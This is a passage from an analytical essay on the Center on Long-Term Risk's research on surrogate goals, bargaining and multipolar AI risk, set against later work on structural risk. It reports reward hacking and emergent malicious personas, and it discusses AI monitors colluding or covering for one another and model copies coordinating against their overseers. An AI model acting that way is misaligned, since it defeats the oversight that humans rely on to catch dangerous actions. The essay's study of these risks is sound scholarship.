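Later papers try to extend the idea to more situations. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and his co-authors let each party hand its decision to a computer program. The programs work out what they would do by default and, if the result would be wasteful, "renegotiate" to replace it with something better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players pay each other, deliberately destroy some of their own gains, and make contracts with outsiders. With outside contracts, safe improvements exist in almost any game where one side's gain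 isn't always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, these additions made safe improvements more frequent and larger, with payments having the greatest effect.

The institute's successor helped continue this work. On 4 March 2020, two days before the group announced its new name, Jesse Clifton published a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It turned the institute's old concerns into research questions, such as how AI systems could make credible commitments and bargain peacefully. The Effective Altruism Foundation had regretted not having this kind of document. Clifton later co-wrote papers on surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites both his agenda and Baumann's post. This is good evidence of influence, though much of that influence was among a small group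 of people who worked together.

### Do language models behave as required?

Ten years after Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on them, as far as they knew. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, they tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money as seriously as a normal threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas.

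The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. Another was to train the model further on suitable responses to each kind of threat. A three-step method broke the task into separate requests. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as the corresponding normal one, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The researchers also tried this method with special training for the rewriting step.

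Extra training matched the responses to the two kinds of threat most closely. The three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple instruction did much worse. The researchers also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and extra training changed them by about 9. The simple instruction changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10 if it couldn't. On balance, the researchers preferred the three-step method.

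The experiment had no threatener who could choose between threats, so it didn't test whether a surrogate goal would draw threats away from what people care about. The researchers also had to adjust the models' normal behaviour by rewriting their instructions. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to normal ones.

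The models are also old. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the extra training took place in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. No test on the leading models of 2026 has been found. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but a good score would not show whether a rival would believe them.

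The Center on Long-Term Risk paid for part of this work, and Clifton was a co-author. The work is therefore directly linked to the institute, from Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 idea to the experiment he led.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk does now

Safe Pareto improvements are still one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main interests. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff had begun to draft policies that would make advanced AIs more likely to use these improvements, and planned to turn the drafts into specific requests to AI companies in 2026. They were also studying when AIs would adopt such methods without help, and when attempts to promote them might do harm. No report of what came of these plans has turned up.

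The other interest is why language models sometimes take on malicious personalities. The Center's researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to behave maliciously in many others. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model learns from training. The Center reports that Anthropic found the technique effective in preventing both reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, and the wider misalignment that can follow.

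Other researchers have tested this part of the Center's recent work more than any other. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's fear that a small change might turn a helpful system into a harmful one, although nothing in the review links the research to him. The staff's stated reason for the research is close to Gloor's. They consider malicious personalities an especially worrying failure for anyone who wants to prevent s-risks.

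The Center on Long-Term Risk remains small. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and the research director who took over part of his role left in August. The Center was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. Its *Transparency* page lists Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among its institutional donors.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that has funded research on cooperation between AI systems since 2021, also helped pay for the Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished research on whether models become spiteful when they train on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. The grant shows a working relationship between the two organisations, but it is not evidence that the institute's early essays led to the foundation's creation.

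## How far did it anticipate later work on multipolar and structural risk?

Around 2020, several researchers complained that AI safety research had concentrated on one all-powerful machine with one goal, such as the paperclip maximiser, and had neglected situations where many people and many systems act at once. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that much of the technical research on catastrophic AI risks dealt with one person giving tasks to one system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, still called the dangers of interacting AI agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied".

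The Foundational Research Institute published work on races, bargaining and extortion years earlier, which seems to contradict the critics' charge, but some of the same texts assume a single winner and recommend a single ruler. Whether they answer the charge depends on what each critic thought was missing, since the critics meant different things.

### What the critics thought was missing

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting harms from AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also look at how AI changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI.

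They took an example from the First World War. On one reading of its origins, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

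Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test, a risk is structural if it would stay about as high after one person or organisation behaved better. Responding to the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a stricter reading, associating the word "structural" with cases in which no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash would not count as structural on Shah's reading, since the engineers made a bad choice, though under pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is easier to apply, so it is the better one to use on the institute's texts.

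Critch and Krueger were more concerned with how many people and AI systems would be involved. They argued that a world with one powerful AI under one person's control would not stay that way for long. Outsiders would demand a share of control, and the system's makers might fall out over how to use it. The makers could also earn money by selling copies, and other laboratories would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger did not claim that this must end in disaster. Some precedents were encouraging. Governments had agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer within 14 years of the discovery, and engineers run the internet's protocols by rough consensus. But trading programs had helped to cause the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. Critch and Krueger concluded that researchers should prepare for many people and many systems without waiting to learn which precedent was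 the better guide.

A year later, Critch (2021) described the danger as a process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the group keeps going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. In his main story, companies that let software manage them outcompete the rest and begin to trade mostly with one another. They supply people with such cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. Eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, but the ending is the same because competition pushes in the same direction.

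The outcome in Critch's story requires some misaligned AI as well as competition. With competition alone, a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could join the same network, produce as efficiently as the others and spend its profits on people. Critch rules this out by supposing that the companies' real goals are opaque products of training that only roughly match what their owners want.

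*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no AI to seek power. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need their work. If AI does the work, that need disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to give its citizens a say. People could lose influence even as they grow richer. If they control all of an economy worth 100 today and later control 300 in an economy worth 10,000, they have three times as much but control only 3 per cent of the economy. The paper also considers a worse case, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

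The institute may have failed to predict gradual disempowerment, but this is a hypothesis about the future and may never happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others, so the category includes overfishing as well as war. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

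Two contributors to the report by Hammond and colleagues, Oesterheld and Clifton, had worked for the institute or its successor. The report's discussion of extortion and broken commitments resembles the institute's early writings partly because these contributors were continuing their own work.

### Is an AI race a structural risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test can be applied to the race model that Tomasik relied on. In the version by Armstrong and his colleagues where no team knows anyone's capability, two bitterly hostile teams each choose half of full safety, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Suppose one team switches to full safety and the other doesn't change. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than half the possible range, which happens one time in eight. The rival wins the other seven times and causes a disaster in half of them, so the risk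 falls only to 44 per cent.

The risk falls to 12 per cent if the rival learns of the decision and adjusts. The rival no longer has to cut so many corners to stay ahead, so its best choice is to raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. The table gives the same calculation for more teams, with skill and corner-cutting weighted equally.

| Teams | All teams race | One team becomes fully safe and the rest carry on | One team becomes fully safe and the rest adjust |
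|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 12% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 12 | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The race is structural by this test when it has five or more teams, since one team's good behaviour then makes almost no difference. With two teams, the answer depends on whether the rival can see and trust a change in the other's behaviour, which is the verification problem that worried Tomasik and his readers.

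Tomasik wrote mainly about two countries and gave only a few lines to his worry about a dozen private developers. The model supports that worry, but it also implies that the two-country case, which takes up most of the essay, is the less structural one.

### The themes compared

The table compares seven themes from the later literature with what the institute had published before 2019. It counts only securely dated wording, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the arms-race essay and the journal article by Sotala and Gloor. It excludes Tomasik's essays on astronomical suffering and on AI because he edited both in 2019.

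| Theme | In the texts before 2019 | A few words as evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Stated | "Arms races encourage risk-taking" | Arms-race essay |
| Commitment failure | Stated for countries | "better enforcement against defection by one state" | Arms-race essay |
| Extortion | Stated | "a way of extorting the other entity" | Sotala and Gloor |
| Competition that erodes values | Stated | "sacrificing some of their values and getting outcompeted" | Sotala and Gloor |
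| Gradual loss of human control through institutions | Hinted at | "if the incentives are sufficiently badly aligned" | Sotala and Gloor |
| Collusion among AI agents | Omitted | Nearest remark, about companies: "we have anti-trust laws" | Arms-race essay |
| Interacting near-term systems | Hinted at, in a quotation about military robots | "set in confrontation with each other" | Arms-race essay |

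The four themes stated in the texts all involve rivals with different goals. The weaker rows concern ordinary institutions, systems well short of superintelligence, and agents that cooperate when they shouldn't.

The "hinted at" verdict on gradual loss of control is a judgement, and arguably a generous one. Sotala and Gloor argued that bad incentives could fill the world with suffering against everyone's wishes, which is close to Critch's idea of a process that nobody controls. But they didn't describe how people would lose their jobs, then their bargaining power, and then their influence over governments. That account is the main contribution of Kulveit and colleagues.

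The institute's values may explain part of this omission. Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. For someone who cares above all about suffering, that loss matters mainly if whatever takes over causes more suffering than people would. Tomasik headed a section of his essay on astronomical suffering "Even a human-controlled future is likely to increase suffering". The surviving wording dates from 2019, but the view fits the institute's other writing. Its researchers had less reason than most to ask how people would lose control, because they didn't think human control was enough to make the future good.

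### A single winner and a single ruler

The strongest evidence that the institute did not anticipate the later work is Tomasik's premise that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world. On this view, many actors compete to build AI, but only one holds power afterwards. Critch and Krueger's argument about copies, rivals and outside demands applies to the period after the first AI is built, which the arms-race essay leaves out. Tomasik later came to expect several powerful systems to coexist for a time, but he explained this in his essay on AI, which he edited too late for it to count as anticipating that work.

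Despite this premise, the essay is relevant to structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology makes a contest look more winner-take-all. Tomasik argued that AI does, and that this belief leads countries to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The belief creates this pressure whether or not there would really be a single winner. Tomasik therefore explains a good deal about how a contest among many actors becomes dangerous, but very little about a world in which many powerful systems continue to coexist.

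Sotala and Gloor organised their 2017 paper around a single ruler, or singleton. One part covers suffering that a superintelligent AI could prevent as a singleton, and the next covers suffering such an AI might cause. They wrote that an AI with human values should "attempt to establish a singleton" to prevent the worst outcomes. They thought other routes to a singleton, such as a world government, were unlikely to succeed soon.

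Sotala and Gloor's case for a singleton is far from later work on many actors, but their reason for wanting one was structural. Competition can force people to give up what they value, and a singleton would end the competition. They saw the problem that Critch later described and chose the most centralised solution available. Critch instead suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies and systems to interact.

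Later work also makes the singleton look worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people reliably only because they depended on people's work. An AI that ruled alone would not depend on it. This might not matter if the AI's goals were right, but if they were wrong, people could not correct it by striking or taking their business elsewhere. Mark Gubrud, a writer on military technology whom Tomasik quotes at length, had already warned that a world government "could become a global tyranny". He preferred international laws and norms that left countries free to run their local affairs. Tomasik quoted this warning but still named a single world government as perhaps the best hope.

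A smaller criticism, which applies at least as much to later work, is that the institute treated each faction as if it had one mind. In Tomasik's account of compromise, "the ecologists" and "the animal welfarists" bargain like two people, though he mentions that subgroups might break away from a deal. Members of real factions disagree, and Critch and Krueger expect even the makers of a powerful AI to quarrel once they have it. But Critch and Krueger also count a well-organised institution as one person, and they admit that nobody knows when this is justified.

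### Competition that nobody controls

The strongest evidence that the institute anticipated this later work is in passages describing harm that no one intends. In the arms-race essay, Tomasik compares countries with companies in a market. Competition makes the companies worse off but benefits their customers, which is why governments forbid companies to agree on prices. Countries racing to build "a quick, hacky AI" are likewise each worse off for competing, even without a careless engineer or a malicious leader, and he suggests, half seriously, that the unsafe AIs may be the ones to benefit.

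Tomasik's passage on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, comes even closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. He reports an argument by the writer Mike Treder that advanced nanotechnology would let countries make their own goods and energy, so they would trade less and have less to lose from attacking one another. In that case, the technology would make war more likely by working as intended. Tomasik was not fully convinced, because countries would still want to trade knowledge, but he added that the leading country might attack before others could overtake it.

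Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main military example has the same form. AI might help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines. The enemy would fear losing its ability to retaliate and might strike first in a crisis, even if it did not want war and no AI took part in the fighting. Tomasik had published a similar argument at least three years earlier, though he applied it to nanotechnology and had borrowed it from someone else.

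The early writings also proposed the same kinds of remedies as later work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that one company or country often can't solve structural problems alone. They call for shared norms and institutions, which require agreement on what the problem is and where to draw the line, a way to check compliance, and a credible punishment for cheating. Tomasik's list from 2013 to 2016 includes better treaties, verification, and international bodies that can punish a state for defecting. Sotala and Gloor recommend reducing the risk of arms races as well as doing technical work. They cite a warning by Bostrom and two colleagues that in turbulent times governments may abandon earlier agreements and hastily pass badly designed rules.

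Tomasik expected less from such measures than Zwetsloot and Dafoe did. He quoted Greenwood's finding that no agreement had stopped a technical advance that the United States wanted and was able to make. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were encouraged by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Both agreements succeeded, but the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol did not offer any country control of the world. If countries come to believe, as Tomasik did, that AI could offer such control, his pessimism is the more relevant guide.

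The arms-race essay covers pressures inside a country or a company much less. It has no example like that of the Uber engineers who switched off the brakes to protect their jobs, and apart from a possible moratorium it hardly covers how a government might regulate private developers. This is a serious omission because most leading AI now comes from private companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought domestic regulators most often fail because they lack money and expertise.

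### AI agents that fail together or cooperate too well

The clearest gaps in the early writings concern systems that are far from superintelligent. Hammond and colleagues tested two language models that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model followed its own rules. Both had the same goal, so a compromise between values would not have helped.

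Other experiments that Hammond and colleagues report are closer to the institute's concerns. In one, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a lake of fish, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In another, language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when the countries started on neutral terms and had peaceful options.

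The models in these experiments are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many cases of miscoordination. They don't expect it to solve conflict in the same way, since more capable agents may be better at pursuing selfish aims. The experiments are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but they show that racing and overuse of shared resources can appear without a superintelligent AI or a prize as large as the universe. The institute's authors rarely considered such modest cases. The closest examples before 2019 are Baumann's 2018 experiment with simple learners and Tomasik's quotation from Gubrud about robot armies too complex for anyone to understand.

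Collusion is the most revealing omission because the institute nearly always treated cooperation as good. Tomasik recognized exceptions, pointing out that the police benefit if the prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma betray each other, and that consumers benefit when companies compete. But he didn't ask whether people might need AI systems to betray each other.

Some plans for controlling AI rely on one system to check another's work or expose its faults. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. But the second monitor adds nothing if it covers for the first. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems may learn to collude without their developers' knowledge, and that systems produced by the same process may not need to exchange messages to do so.

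The institute anticipated part of the later work on cooperation and collusion between AI agents. In 2017 Oesterheld argued that agents who reason in similar ways have grounds to cooperate even when they can't communicate. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of reasoning among the ways to avoid conflict between AI agents. Copies of one model could presumably also use it to work together against the people overseeing them. Oesterheld's paper didn't cover that risk, as it was about cooperation between distant civilisations, where there is no overseer to deceive.

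Governments have begun to treat groups of AI agents as a practical matter. The *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, runs to more than 100 pages and has separate sections on failures in how agents interact and in how people govern them, as well as a glossary of risk factors and controls. The institute never tried to write anything so practical, and in 2013 it had no such agents to write about.

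### Who had the ideas first?

The institute was not the first to write about most of these themes, even where it anticipated later work. Its writers generally acknowledged this. Tomasik's arms-race essay links to Shulman and Armstrong's 2009 paper on arms control, and Sotala and Gloor cite the same paper on the danger of races. Both texts also use the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Chalmers had mentioned a possible AI arms race before Tomasik did, and Tomasik quoted him.

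The idea that competition could destroy what people value came from Bostrom in 2004, as Tomasik and his colleagues said. Bostrom returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he discussed a world with many digital minds. The economist Robin Hanson had been writing about economies of copied minds since the 1990s and described one in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). Sotala and Gloor cited Hanson's book mainly to disagree with it.

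Fearon had already set out the theory of failed commitments in 1995. Tomasik added the question of what a deal would look like if the parties were competing for control of the future.

The institute's best claim to originality is its work on extortion, though Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds in order to blackmail others. Gloor, Sotala and their colleagues made this a central concern and looked for ways to make such threats harmless. No earlier work that did both has turned up. Hammond and colleagues now list extortion both as a form of conflict and as a danger of letting AI agents make binding commitments.

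| Theme | Earlier source | The institute's own step |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Shulman and Armstrong, 2009 | Applied it to charitable giving and international cooperation in 2013 |
| Commitment failure | Fearon, 1995 | Applied bargaining to control of the far future in 2013 |
| Competition that erodes values | Bostrom, 2004 | Connected it with astronomical suffering in 2017 |
| Economies of digital minds | Hanson, from the 1990s; Bostrom, 2014 | Stressed that productive workers might be miserable |
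| Extortion | Bostrom, 2014, in a brief remark | Made it a research topic from 2016 and proposed surrogate goals |

Those who later made the charge of neglect seem to have taken little notice of these texts. In 2021 Critch listed earlier work that had treated AI risk as a process nobody controls. He named the race model, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and two essays by Scott Alexander, but nothing by the institute. One of those essays was *Meditations on Moloch*, which Sotala and Gloor had used in 2017 to make a similar point about AI and incentives. The list wasn't meant to be complete, so Critch may have read the institute's work, but the omission makes it hard to argue that his idea came from it.

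Critch thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were finding these risks, but that people who build and study AI systems gave them too little attention. Most of the institute's texts are essays, so they support that complaint more than they refute it. Surrogate goals and Baumann's experiment were exceptions, but both were small and came near the end of the period.

The institute is therefore a partial counterexample. Its writers considered rival actors and bad incentives, and they proposed institutions as well as better machines. But they usually imagined the rivalry ending with one AI or one government in charge, and they gave little thought to how people might lose control long before then through companies, markets and ordinary software.
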